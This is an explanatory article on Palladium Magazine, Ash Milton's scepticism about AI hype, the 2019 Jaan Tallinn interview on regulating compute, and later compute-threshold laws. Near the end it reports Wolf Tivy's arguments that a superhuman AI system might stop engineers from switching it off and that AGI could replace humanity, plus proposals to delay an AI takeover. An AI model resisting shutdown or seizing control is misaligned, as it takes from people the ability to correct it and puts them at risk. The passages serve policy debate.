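# Ash Milton and Palladium Magazine's writing on AI and governance

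## The magazine, its editors and Ash Milton's role

Palladium is a San Francisco magazine about governance, meaning how states, institutions and ruling groups run a society. Jonah Bennett and Wolf Tivy founded it in September 2018. Its writers have covered AI since at least 2019, alongside a much larger body of work on China, industry, elite universities and political theory. Ash Milton, a writer from Vancouver, contributed from the magazine's first month until November 2023 and was one of its editors for part of that time. He wrote one of its essays on AI, a sceptical piece about investor hype published in August 2023. Tivy and outside writers wrote much of the rest, so Milton's views on AI should be distinguished from the magazine's.

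### Money and neighbours

The American Governance Foundation, a nonprofit charity, publishes Palladium. The articles are free to read online, without advertisements, and members pay for a quarterly print edition and invitations to events. Paying supporters also get new articles early, according to *Stay up-to-date*, Palladium's newsletter page. Palladium says its income comes from readers, philanthropic grants and a "major gift" from Pardon, which is underwriting its print and digital work in 2026. It announced the gift on 23 January 2026, according to its list of announcements. Palladium gives no figures for these sources, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the budget comes from one backer.

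Bismarck Analysis, a political risk consultancy, helps run Palladium's daily operations, editorial work and social media. Its founder, Samo Burja, is also the magazine's editor-in-chief. This overlap is relevant when the magazine writes about geopolitics, because the firm works in that field.

Other magazines with readers in technology and policy are funded differently. The payments company Stripe took on *Works in Progress* in 2022. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good), backed *Asterisk* at its launch the same year. Economists, historians and policy researchers write much of *Works in Progress*, while *Asterisk* draws on researchers and forecasters close to effective altruism. Palladium's contributors are harder to categorise. Within six weeks in 2019, it published Tanner Greer on a newly translated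 speech by Xi Jinping, Nathan Pinkoski on French republicanism and Sarah Constantin on medicine that might slow ageing. Politically, Palladium is probably closest to *American Affairs*, a policy quarterly whose deputy editor, Gladden Pappin, argued about liberalism and the state on Palladium's podcast in July 2019.

Palladium covers AI differently from *Asterisk* and *Works in Progress*. *Asterisk* published an issue on AI in 2023 and tends to treat the subject as a matter of evidence, forecasting and safety, while *Works in Progress* focuses more on how technologies spread and contribute to growth. Palladium also devoted a print issue to AI in 2023. In *Make Yourself Human Again*, Tivy (2024) told an audience of religious transhumanists that because Palladium is "a political philosophy magazine", the issue was meant to examine the ideologies people hold about AI, with little attention to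 the science or engineering. He considered these ideologies fundamentally theological. This approach is unusual, but readers who want to know what a given model can do will need other sources.

### Governance futurism

Palladium calls its subject, the future of how people govern societies, "Governance Futurism", and its website puts the term under the magazine's name. Tivy explained the idea to the podcaster Jarvis (2021) in *Governance Futurism with Wolf Tivy*. He had trained as a mechanical engineer and worked on fuel cells before he concluded that engineering was not what held progress back. The problems that bothered him seemed to share a cause, bad government. He considered responses such as a company, a political movement or an awareness campaign, but decided that a better theory of governing had to come first, because "we actually don't know what we're doing with running a civilization."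 Someone would then have to persuade whoever holds power and build the institutions to put the theory into practice.

Tivy argued that people get most of their ideas from outside themselves, so an idea lasts only if an institution, such as a magazine, keeps producing it. He thinks the present elite asks how to get ahead in its society, and he wanted Palladium to help supply one that asks what the society is for. The programme he described to Jarvis includes bringing manufacturing back to the West and taking responsibility for the climate and ecosystems. Both depend on recovering the skill of deliberately designing institutions. He rejected central planning, however, citing Brasília as its best outcome and the Soviet Union as its worst.

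Palladium calls itself non-partisan, which seems fair as far as political parties go, but the magazine began with a thesis. In an essay for the first print issue, Tivy recalled that the 2018 launch article centred on "the exhaustion and looming failure of liberalism", and that the project aimed to replace liberalism as the governing worldview while keeping its achievements.

The weakest part of the case is its theory of power. Tivy told Jarvis that almost everything in society happens by the design, or at least the "implicit intention", of the ruling class. An observer can read an implicit intention into nearly any outcome after the fact, so the claim is hard to test. Tivy's own history of American decline also fits the theory badly. He admitted that he had no single explanation for why things went wrong around 1973, and pointed to the retirement of people who had trained before the Second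 World War, the disillusion of the generation after them, and globalisation, which took away ordinary workers' bargaining power. Some of those causes seem to have happened to the ruling class, and it is hard to see who intended them.

The magazine's writing on technology relies heavily on *state capacity*, a more modest idea that survives that objection. State capacity is a government's ability to decide on a policy and carry it out. Tivy's example was nuclear power. Working reactors have existed for decades, but Western countries make too little use of them, so he saw no reason to expect a new kind of reactor, or fusion, to change much. On this reasoning, an invention matters only as much as the surrounding institutions allow.

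AI challenges the theory that institutions decide what tools are for. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work and act on its own. *Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, want. *Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Because advanced AI needs so much compute, it is one of the few things a government could try to control. Palladium took the title of its July 2019 interview with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, from his suggestion that concentrated computing power might need regulation. In his 2024 talk, Tivy argued that AGI is not a technology, because technologies are tools and AGI would act for itself. If he is right, the theory doesn't cover AGI, though it still holds for any AI that remains a tool. Milton and Tivy took different sides on whether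 AI would remain a tool within a few months of each other in 2023.

### Who edited Palladium

Flux's biographical note *Jonah Bennett* describes him as a former editor-in-chief who came to the magazine after four years of national security journalism and a short spell at a think tank. He was editor-in-chief in 2019. According to The National Memo's *Leaked E-Mails Show Links Between Racist Networks And ‘Mainstream’ Conservatives*, the news site Splinter reported that year on emails from 2015 to 2018 in a private white nationalist group chat, in which Bennett had taken a large part. Bennett denied the connection and said he had befriended white nationalists to gather information about them.

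He kept recording Palladium's podcast with Tivy and Milton until at least 29 November 2019. He does not appear in any of the 18 episodes on Palladium's *Podcasts* page from late March to October 2020, which suggests that he had stepped back over the winter. The listings include no reason for his absence.

Tivy was editor-in-chief by May 2021, when he spoke to Jarvis. He was still editing the magazine in the autumn of 2023, and by his own account he both edited and wrote for its twelfth print issue, on AI. Burja took over within months. In early 2024 the podcaster Khan introduced Burja, in *Samo Burja Palladium Magazine China Russia and the Future of Eurasia*, as a long-time contributor who "now helms" Palladium. The November 2026 masthead lists Burja as editor-in-chief and Tivy as editor-at-large.

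The magazine's leadership stayed within one circle. Bennett, Tivy and Milton all come from Vancouver, and Tivy told Jarvis about a small network of ambitious young people there who had met partly through the internet. Burja had shaped the magazine's thinking well before he ran it. In 2021, Tivy named him as a source of his own outlook, citing Burja's "great founder theory", the idea that new social institutions come from especially talented individuals and small groups.

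### What Milton did

Milton's first article for Palladium, on Eastern Europe's quarrel with Brussels, appeared on 29 September 2018. By the end of that year he had published four more, on charter cities, China's Belt and Road plan, Pierre Trudeau and Catholic political thought. His author page, *Ash Milton*, lists 17 pieces, including one written with Stephen Pimentel and interviews with the astronomer Martin Rees and the mercenary Simon Mann. The last of the 17 is from 24 November 2023. Many of them discuss state power, but only the August 2023 essay is explicitly about AI.

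Milton was on the podcast from its first episode, which Palladium released by February 2019 with Bennett, Tivy and Milton as the panel. The earliest dated evidence that he held an editor's title is from 17 April 2020, when Palladium introduced Tivy, Milton and Matt Ellison as the magazine's editors in the notes to *Building a Holistic Political Economy* (2020). Thirteen months later, Tivy told Jarvis that Milton had worked with the founders "pretty much the whole time" and that he and Milton were now the editorial team. In September 2022, Palladium called Milton managing editor in the notes to an interview with him about the French revolutionary priest Henri Grégoire, which are reproduced in Play Podcasts' directory *Palladium Podcast*.

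Milton's role after September 2022 is less clear. The note at the foot of his August 2023 essay in Palladium, *You Can't Trust the AI Hype*, gives his title as contributing editor. He may have moved to a lighter role by that summer, but the note is poor evidence for the date because the magazine seems to update such notes long after publication. The one under Tivy's 2019 interview with Tallinn carries a title that Tivy acquired later. The listing of Milton's articles also gives the AI essay a second date, 7 August 2026, which looks like the date of its latest revision. Other descriptions stayed in place after they were out of date. The podcast's general description still named Bennett as a host years after he had stopped appearing in episodes. Dated episode notes and interviews are more reliable, and they place Milton among the editors from April 2020 to September 2022. A note from September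 2023 refers to Tivy and Ellison as "Palladium editors", which does not rule out a third. None of the dated sources lists Milton as editor-in-chief.

Milton's influence is easiest to see on the podcast, where he appeared more often than anyone else at the magazine between October 2021 and November 2022. Of the 19 episodes that Play Podcasts has from that period, he interviewed the guests alone in 11 and talked with Tivy in two more, while Tivy hosted three by himself. Milton's guests included the sinologist Geremie Barmé, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel on aristocratic tutoring, and a correspondent reporting from Kharkiv during the Russian invasion. He and Tivy previewed the fourth print issue, on the cultivation of elites, and discussed whether digital management was becoming the ruling philosophy of both China and the West.

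There is no documentation of whether Milton, as managing editor, commissioned articles, rewrote them, or mostly kept the schedule, or of how much he helped choose the themes of the print issues. Tivy, by contrast, claimed a large role for himself. He described the governance programme to Jarvis as "my big vision", and said he had made environmentalism part of the magazine because he thought it was important.

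On AI, too, people other than Milton made the identifiable choices. Bennett and Tivy interviewed the AI researcher Nick Cassimatis about AGI in June 2019. Tivy conducted the Tallinn interview, discussed AI grand strategy with Pasha Kamyshev in January 2020, and talked to Dan Faggella that April about AI as a "superweapon" of totalitarian control. Tivy and Ellison presented the AI Conclave, a month of study in Spain that Palladium co-hosted in November 2023. Palladium's *Wolf Tivy* page lists both essays on AI and humanism from the end of that year. Milton may have edited or argued over some of this work, but the credits do not show it.

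Even the sceptical line that Milton took in August 2023 had appeared in the magazine before. Ryan Khurana's "The Threat of Automation Is a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy", published in July 2019, blamed AI hype for pushing companies into disastrous attempts to automate. Milton returned to that complaint after the release of ChatGPT, with a broader theory of why the technology industry produces such hype and its consequences.

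## Ash Milton on state capacity and AI hype

Milton wrote about government for five years before he wrote about AI, and most of his scepticism about AI comes from that earlier work. He kept asking who can set a goal for a society and organise enough people to reach it. His answer changed from secure states to the founders of new organisations, and finally to small alliances of families, but he never thought a technology could do this.

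### Government in the earlier essays

A charter city is a new city or zone with its own laws and institutions, which foreigners sometimes help to design or run. The economist Paul Romer popularised the idea in 2009, and libertarians liked it because they hoped such cities would let markets escape slow governments. Milton (2018), in *Why Charter Cities Won’t Lead to Decentralized Government*, expected the opposite. He argued that a government will create an autonomous city only if it thinks it will gain from one, and that only a government that feels secure can take the risk.

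Milton compared Shenzhen with Honduras. The Chinese Communist Party provided Shenzhen's land and legal framework, and it could bypass the mid-level officials whose failings it wanted to correct. Honduras also drew up a framework for special zones, but progress stalled. Romer left after the transparency committee he was supposed to chair never met, and a member of the original oversight commission blamed Hondurans in power who had no stake in the zones. Milton inferred that the country's leaders did not control their own elite well enough to go ahead. Chinese-backed zones near Lagos complicate his rule, since he counted the region as insecure. He explained them by saying that China supplied the missing strength. That is plausible, but it leaves the looser claim that some strong state must back the city, whether or not the city is on its territory.

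Milton's *Mariana Mazzucato Has Reinvigorated the Most Important Battle in Economics* (2019) considers how states lose their abilities. It reviews *The Value of Everything*, in which Mazzucato, an economist, asks which activities create wealth and which only capture it. She puts much of finance in the second group. For example, after the Australian bank Macquarie bought the British utility Thames Water, it raised the company's debt to £7.8 billion over six years. Governments had paid for early research behind the internet, GPS and Google's search algorithm, but came to believe they could not do such work well. They cut budgets and outsourced. Mazzucato cites a finding that US agencies approved billing rates for contractors that were 1.83 times what the agencies paid their own employees. Milton thought the worst damage was to state capacity, because governments that stop doing difficult work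 lose the ability to do it.

Milton mentions only briefly that Mazzucato offers no full theory of value of her own. This gap is a weakness, since without such a theory it is hard to distinguish extraction from any profitable business a critic dislikes. Milton's essay on AI has the same gap.

*Only the State Can Succeed at Decentralization* (2020) describes what Milton thought a capable state would look like during the pandemic. He argued that central governments are good at scale and coordination, that local groups are better at experimenting and know their own conditions, and that a good government uses each to strengthen the other. His best example is Taiwan, where the digital minister, Audrey Tang, worked with a community of programmers called g0v on apps that tracked supplies of face masks in real time, which reduced shortages. By contrast, American companies that wanted to make COVID-19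 tests had to wait for emergency authorisations. Milton suggested that Washington work directly with whichever cities and states could organise people, and perhaps let some cities become special zones. He admitted that the United States could not easily copy Taiwan, a small, homogeneous and highly educated island.

That essay also accepts a standard argument against central planning, that no central office can collect the knowledge a planner needs because it is scattered among many people. Milton later worried about markets for a related reason.

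Milton's *The Rebirth of Industrial Mastery* (2021) turns from governments to founders. He wrote that major institutions are the remains of "dead plans", kept going by people who don't share the original purpose. Western Union built a telegraph monopoly in the nineteenth century and survives as a payments company, but it never regained its place in communications. New goals need new founders, who in turn need what Milton calls social sanction, or approval from people with authority that shows others a risky path is worth taking. His main example of a state giving that approval is the Apollo programme. James Webb, who ran NASA, and the engineer Charles Stark Draper had both done similar work during the Second World War, so the government knew whom to trust. His modern example is Elon Musk's SpaceX.

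This theory explains successes better than it predicts them. Many founders win approval and money and then build nothing of lasting use, as Milton complained when he dismissed the technology sector's "founder" image as conformity posing as disruption. His account gives investors in AI no way to tell in advance which founders will build something lasting, which is what they would need to know.

### How Milton explains the hype

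Milton begins *You Can't Trust the AI Hype*, his August 2023 essay for Palladium, with a story about a friend who had sold a start-up and gone to work in another industry. The friend had an intern watch footage and label it by hand, then called the result AI. If the people paying liked it, his team could build the software later.

Milton explains this behaviour by who benefits from it. The technology industry has an advantage in solving what people believe are engineering problems, and something close to a monopoly on what they believe are software problems. It therefore gains by persuading everyone that all important problems are of this kind, and Milton calls it an "epistemic cartel", a group that profits by shaping what others believe. Venture capital firms do much of the daily persuading. They excite young people about a field, buy early stakes in the companies those people start, and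 benefit when later investors believe the same story and buy in at a higher price. His cautionary example is Tesla, where Musk tried to automate car assembly but had to redesign the process around people, because robots could not handle small judgements about screws and fasteners that workers made without thinking.

An incentive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Milton also applies this explanation too broadly. He places Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI development, within the same ideology as the investors because both think machines could displace humanity. Yudkowsky's proposal would destroy the industry's business, so commercial interest cannot explain why he believes machines could do this.

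#### Hidden workers

Milton argues that companies hide the human workers involved because people expect "real" AI to work without humans. He quotes a French founder who joked that "Madagascar is the leader in French artificial intelligence" because French start-ups send so much of the work there. He also reports that up to 40 per cent of companies branded as AI in Europe use no machine learning.

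His best-known example is Google Duplex, a service that telephoned restaurants to book tables. Milton writes that it needed human help in 40 per cent of calls a year after launch. The figures come from The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019), but he added them up wrongly. Google said that people started about 25 per cent of the calls and stepped into about 15 per cent of the automated ones, which makes roughly 36 per cent of all calls. The mistake is small, and people made three of the reporters' four successful bookings, a higher share than either figure. The age of the evidence matters more, because Duplex in 2019 belonged to an earlier generation of AI than the chatbots that had set off the excitement Milton was writing about.

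A more current example is Scale AI, which sold labelled training data to customers including OpenAI and the US military. It hired about 240,000 workers, many of them in Africa and Asia, through a separately branded agency, Remotasks. The Week's *Alexandr Wang*, a profile of Scale's founder that draws on Forbes, gives the same number. Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* openly describes the agency and reports that nearly 75 per cent of more than 5,000 workers in the company's own survey rated their experience at least four out of five. Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers* reports workers' complaints about collecting social media data and handling sensitive content.

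Milton was right that the work would continue, but less convincing about why companies conceal it. He thought investors would find an outsourcing business much less attractive than an AI business, and Scale was valued at $7.3 billion when he wrote. In June 2025 Meta paid about twice that for part of Scale, an investment described in Time's *Meta's $15 Billion Scale AI Deal Could Leave Gig Workers Behind*. Given its experience with AI, Meta presumably knew how Scale produced its data.

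#### Prices that repeat a story

The economist Friedrich Hayek described prices as a way of pooling knowledge. Each buyer and seller acts on what they know, and the price combines that knowledge without anyone having to collect it. Milton objects that this works only when people's judgements are fairly independent. If most investors have absorbed the same story about AI, the price mainly reflects the story. Investors who see through it may still buy to profit while the price rises, and Milton quotes George Soros saying that Soros himself does this.

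This is the strongest part of the essay, but Milton chose an unlucky example. He pointed to the chipmaker Nvidia, whose market value had risen by $700 billion in 2023 and whose shares traded at almost 20 times expected revenue. Nvidia was then worth a little over $1 trillion, so investors were expecting sales of roughly $55 billion a year. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) says that in November 2026 Nvidia reported sales of $115.8 billion for a single quarter, so the price Milton treated as a symptom of hype was, if anything, too low.

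Milton's defenders could answer that the sales are now hard to interpret. Nvidia has invested in its own customers and backed loans for their data centres, as Croucher notes, so some of the demand for its chips depends on Nvidia's money. In the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the European Central Bank similarly warns that AI valuations across the industry depend on very ambitious earnings expectations, and that circular financing makes the underlying demand difficult to gauge. Milton's argument probably applies better to the market of 2026 than to the one he described.

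#### Wasted capital

Milton argues that bad prices lead to bad investment, which does more damage than a crash. A crash ends, but the loss of what the misdirected money and talent could have built grows every year. He suggests that AI might even leave the economy worse off. His example of the waste is Twitter, where Musk dismissed about 80 per cent of the staff and the app kept running. Milton concludes that high technology valuations had let the company hire five times as many people as it needed. One social media company is weak evidence for a judgement about the world economy. We also can't infer much from a running app about whether its owner has kept the advertisers or could build anything new with the remaining staff.

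Better evidence has since appeared in Puga (2026), *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*, the ECB analysis behind Croucher's spending figures. Forecasts put the largest American technology companies' total capital spending at about $5.5 trillion by 2030, and most of the big cloud providers spent more cash than their operations brought in during 2026. The ECB thinks the boom could end in overbuilding and wasted capital even if AI transforms the economy. But the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, which Croucher cites as a precedent, also weakens Milton's case. Many of the companies that built the networks went bankrupt, yet demand caught up and people used the networks. Overbuilt AI infrastructure may be less useful later, because chips go out of date much faster than buried cable.

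#### What the interviews add

Milton asked people in several professions what was changing. Sarah, who does post-production work on films in Montreal, said storyboard schedules, once three to six months, had already shrunk to a month or less before AI arrived. A music producer doubted that models trained on other models' output would make better art. Two lawyers, Zach and Shannon, used AI to edit documents and sort contracts. Zach thought support staff might shrink, while Shannon said research still needed a person. An investment manager used ChatGPT for drudgery and said senior people in finance earn their money through relationships.

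Milton concludes that AI will reorganise work and move people to more useful roles. The investment manager's forecast doesn't quite fit that conclusion. He thought firms might hire a quarter as many junior analysts and pay them $120,000 instead of $60,000. That would halve the wage bill and remove three in four junior jobs, and Milton doesn't say where those people would go. Five interviews, some with friends, can't settle the question. Milton himself suspected that the lawyers and financiers had overlooked some of what the tools could do because they were insular.

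From there, Milton makes his broadest claim, that tools operate within social patterns and don't change them. Institutions still grow and decay, bureaucracies expand for their own sake, and people who act for others pursue their own interests. He concludes that anyone who wants to understand AI needs a good theory of society first, which applies the view of the earlier essays to a technology.

Milton's conclusion is surprisingly modest given his earlier views. In 2019 he praised public investment with a clear mission, and in 2020 he wanted a stronger federal centre. In this essay he describes a vast misdirection of capital but proposes no regulation, public investment programme or other AI policy. He treats Washington mainly as another interested party, which sees AI as a security question because that suits its security agencies. He advises small groups to think carefully about AI for themselves.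 When Palladium (2023) reprinted the essay that winter, alongside Tivy's argument that AGI is possible and deadly, it summarised this advice as building "your own epistemic machinery".

### Citizens as human capital

By November 2023 Milton had given up on the state as well. In *You Won't Survive As Human Capital*, Milton (2023) argues that modern governments treat their people as replaceable inputs, "first by immigration, and then eventually by technology". In his view, they can do so because they no longer belong to the groups that founded them. He believes that groups of a few hundred to a few thousand families, bound by kinship and a shared way of life, founded most lasting political orders. His examples include the early Roman patricians and the Norman landholders of England, and he wants readers to form new groups of that kind.

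In August, Milton had said that employers overestimate what AI tools can do. In this essay, he attributes the belief that people are replaceable to the whole system of government, so the belief could do harm even if machines that can replace them never arrive. He also sees falling birth rates as proof that the system is using up the people it needs.

Milton's history is selective, though. He includes the small groups that founded states but leaves out the many that disappeared, so his examples cannot show that such a group is likely to succeed. He also gives little reason to think that families would govern outsiders better than bureaucracies do, even though the Normans ruled a conquered population.

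### The forecasts in late 2026

Milton expected AI to go through more than one bubble. Share prices have been unstable. Chip stocks fell 12 per cent in two sessions around the start of July 2026 (Constantin, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*, 2026). On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, dropped 5.5 per cent and finished 11.9 per cent below its October record (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Reuters' *Tech-stock rout accelerates retreat from the AI trade* (2026) called it "the latest autumn reckoning" for the sector. Two weeks later the index lost 10 per cent in its worst week since 2020. It partly recovered, then fell again on 4 December, when investors were once more asking whether AI sales could cover the cost of infrastructure (EconoTimes, *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop*).

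None of this amounts to a burst bubble yet, let alone several. The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value after the dotcom boom, but in early December 2026 it was about 12 per cent below its peak. Croucher also lists causes that have little to do with whether AI works, including high interest rates and a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive. In support of Milton's forecast, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the ECB counted more than $4 trillion in AI commitments that technology companies keep off their balance sheets. Milton may turn out to be right, but it is too early to tell.

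He also said that the technology would survive any crash, and so far falling prices have hardly slowed it. On 23 November, the first trading day after the Nasdaq's terrible week, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), called it the year's most important result in his field "for now". Nine days later Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, with a counterexample that one of its models had found. These results also limit the argument about hidden labour. People still label data and grade answers for AI companies, but they could not have supplied proofs that no human had found.

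Milton's forecast that AI's real value would be far lower than the hype is harder to judge, because he never says how to measure value. Revenue is evidence against the forecast. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $567 million. Milton could reply that customers follow fashions too. He had written that companies all decided they needed an app, even though most people soon stopped using the apps.

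Productivity is a better test, since it measures what an economy produces for each hour of work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1 per cent in a year, at the low end of the range for the past two years. Growth over the summer beat economists' expectations, as Stanciuc notes, but there is no sign of a sharp rise. Milton has the better of the argument so far if the hype of 2023 was that AI would transform the economy within three years, but the enthusiasts were closer to the truth if it was that machines would soon do difficult intellectual work.

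Milton wrote that nothing in deep learning had "even a theoretical pathway" to changing the basic norms of society or its institutions. That claim has failed, because a theoretical pathway requires only a coherent account of how the change could happen, and his own examples suggest one. Rulers and managers depend on subordinates who can refuse orders, leak or quietly do less than they should, and much of what institutions do is a response to that dependence. An AI system that did the subordinates' work would change that dependence. Such a system could seem very remote in 2023, but AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

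It is not yet clear whether institutions will change that much, and Milton's underlying point may survive. Alignment is a version of the old problem of getting someone who acts for you to do what you want, so replacing officials with AI systems could bring back the same conflict in another form. Milton's wording in November 2023 was also more careful, and it is still defensible. He wrote that no replacement for humans as the agents of history had arisen, and that there was no "certain pathway" to one in the near future.

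## The 2019 Tallinn interview and the 2023 print issue on AI

In July 2019, four years before Milton wrote about AI hype, Tivy interviewed Jaan Tallinn at length for Palladium. Tallinn thought AI might end human control of the world, and had spent about ten years funding work on AI risk and talking to the people who build AI. The transcript, *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power*, contains a policy proposal that later laws partly resemble. Palladium reprinted the interview in its December 2023 print issue on AI, *Silicon Nemesis*, whose other writers disagreed with Tallinn and with one another.

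### Counting processors

Tallinn said that algorithms are very hard to regulate but that large concentrations of computing power are hard to hide, because satellites can help reveal how many processors a site holds and how much energy they use. He said governments should therefore prepare to regulate compute "as we regulate nuclear materials", in case AI development started to get out of hand. He was sure about preparing, but he was not asking for regulation in 2019 and did not know whether it would ever be a good idea. He also admitted that counting processors is much easier than finding out what they are running.

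The proposal is based on the idea that enough compute can make up for a lack of understanding. Evolution produced human intelligence by running a very simple process on a vast scale, and Tallinn thought developers might build AGI the same way without learning why it worked. He joked that humanity's remaining lifetime might be better measured in processor cycles than in years. Tivy asked whether this assumed that compute was what held AGI back. Only in part, Tallinn replied, because faster machines also help people find new ideas. Someone at DeepMind had once told him that AGI felt 300 years away because each experiment took a week, but had since changed his mind.

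The comparison with nuclear materials is flawed because enriched uranium has few uses, whereas companies such as Google and Facebook need enormous amounts of compute for their ordinary business. Tivy saw this as another reason to regulate. He argued that compute was becoming a general form of power, and asked whether Facebook should have more influence than the government over how people think. His suggestion would turn a safety precaution into control over much of the digital economy, and the two men did not settle who should exercise that control.

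### Ten years or fifty

Tivy then turned to institutions, Palladium's main subject. He said society would need a relatively official way to answer the philosophical and mathematical questions about AGI, along with a lot of very good engineering. At some point the state might have to take over AI development, as the US government did with the atomic bomb. If AGI turned out to be a mistake, someone would need the capacity to stop it. Tallinn agreed, "to the degree that you trust government entities." Tivy answered that whoever people trusted would need what he called strategic capacity, the ability to understand the situation and act to change it. He didn't expect existing institutions to manage that, so he thought improving them had become a necessary step in dealing with AI.

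Tallinn said this depended on how much time was left. With ten years, it was "pretty much hopeless to try to get governments up to speed." With 50 or 70 years, the eventual decision-makers would not have been born yet, and redesigning social structures could be very valuable. He thought slow changes would meet little resistance because almost nobody, except perhaps China, thinks long-term. As an example, he gave a story he had heard but not checked, that the organisers of the campaign against smallpox in Africa waited for a new regime wherever the politics were unfavourable. Tivy pointed out that waiting helps only if a good proposal is ready when the chance comes. Tallinn suggested redesigning incentives and building communities that understand the long-term problem, and said people were already doing both. Tivy said Palladium was interested in creating more people who understood these things.

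Neither man applied this reasoning to Tallinn's own forecast. Assuming no other catastrophe, Tallinn's median date for AGI was in the 2040s, 21 to 30 years away, and he put the chance of AGI within ten years at more than 1 per cent. On the median timeline, it would be too early to give up on governments, but there would not be enough time to wait for leaders who have not been born. This timeline mattered most to Palladium because its plan to rebuild institutions would take decades.

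Tivy and Milton hosted Tallinn again in June 2020 for Palladium's *Digital Salon with Jaan Tallinn*, an online discussion about AI research and what it could mean for humanity. Three years before he wrote his sceptical essay, Milton had therefore discussed AI's risks with one of the best-informed people warning about them.

### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers have since used compute to decide which AI models need special attention. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Neither law limits how much compute a company may own. Both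 depend on a figure that the developer calculates, whereas Tallinn wanted to count processors because outsiders could check the number.

In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's threshold therefore missed most of them. Many may still exceed the European threshold, and the European Commission can also designate models below it.

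backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. If a dangerous model needs less compute than expected, someone could train it on an unmonitored cluster. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest could still be above 10^26. If any of them are, Anthropic still has duties under SB 53 as a developer, even though its smaller models are exempt from the rules for individual releases.

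The disclosure weakens the case for thresholds on a single training run more than it weakens Tallinn's broader idea. Companies also use compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms, as Tallinn's story about DeepMind had suggested. But his joke about processor cycles is less accurate, because better algorithms reduce the number of cycles AGI would take, so a limit that seems safe one year could be too high the next.

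Another option is to limit the models' measured abilities. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A model could therefore become more capable without crossing such a limit.

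Other recent proposals would limit what companies do with their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute between customers, safety work and research on stronger models, with an independent auditor checking the figures. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap on compute for improving capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

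Any such cap requires a definition of capabilities work, and companies would have reason to label theirs as something else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer a definition that covers some harmless work to one that misses real capabilities research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates compute and letting outside evaluators verify its key measurements. Applying the definition and verifying the measurements both require access to companies' internal records, since satellite images can't show whether a company is running a safety experiment or training a stronger model.

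### The contents of Silicon Nemesis

In *Silicon Nemesis*, Palladium printed the Tallinn interview, Milton's piece on hype, three essays by Tivy, one by the psychology researcher Miya Perry and a 2019 essay by Ryan Khurana. Burja interviewed the musician Grimes, who also appears on the cover. In *A New Cosmist Moment*, Gelland (2023) compared AI enthusiasts with the Russian Cosmists, who wanted to conquer space and resurrect the dead. The Soviet state used their rocket science and dropped their religion, and Gelland expected powerful patrons to treat today's visionaries the same way.

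#### Tivy on replacement

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* (Tivy, 2023) argued that humans prosper because nothing else competes with them at organised general intelligence, and that AGI could. In Tivy's account, AGI could run mines and factories staffed by robots that build more robots, without human labour. People might remain as owners or bear legal responsibility, but only if they could enforce those positions or if the AI systems had the goal of protecting them.

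Tivy thought neither arrangement would last. Owners who used AI to control other AI would be like rulers who depend on mercenaries. Making the systems benevolent would be difficult because engineers usually learn from failures, and a superhuman system that failed might stop them from switching it off. Fully automated industry would not need an environment people could live in. Tivy ended by asking readers to choose between replacing humanity with AGI and stopping AGI so that humanity could survive.

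Tivy's account of power is persuasive, since a legal title is worth little if its owner can't enforce it. But a class can lose power without dying out. Tivy wrote that classes without the power to defend their position always disappear over time, yet many aristocratic families survived the loss of their power, and some kept their money. Tivy could answer that those families lived among other humans, who needed the same air and food. His extinction argument therefore depends heavily on what AI-run industry would do to the environment, which he discussed in only one short paragraph.

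#### Tivy on singletons

Four months later, Tivy argued in Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) that nobody can solve alignment. A *singleton* is a single agent or order with lasting control over the whole world. According to Tivy, Yudkowsky's original plan was to build a friendly singleton before anyone could build a hostile one. A system with that much power would have to keep its original values and remain a single agent indefinitely, and Tivy gave three reasons why it could not.

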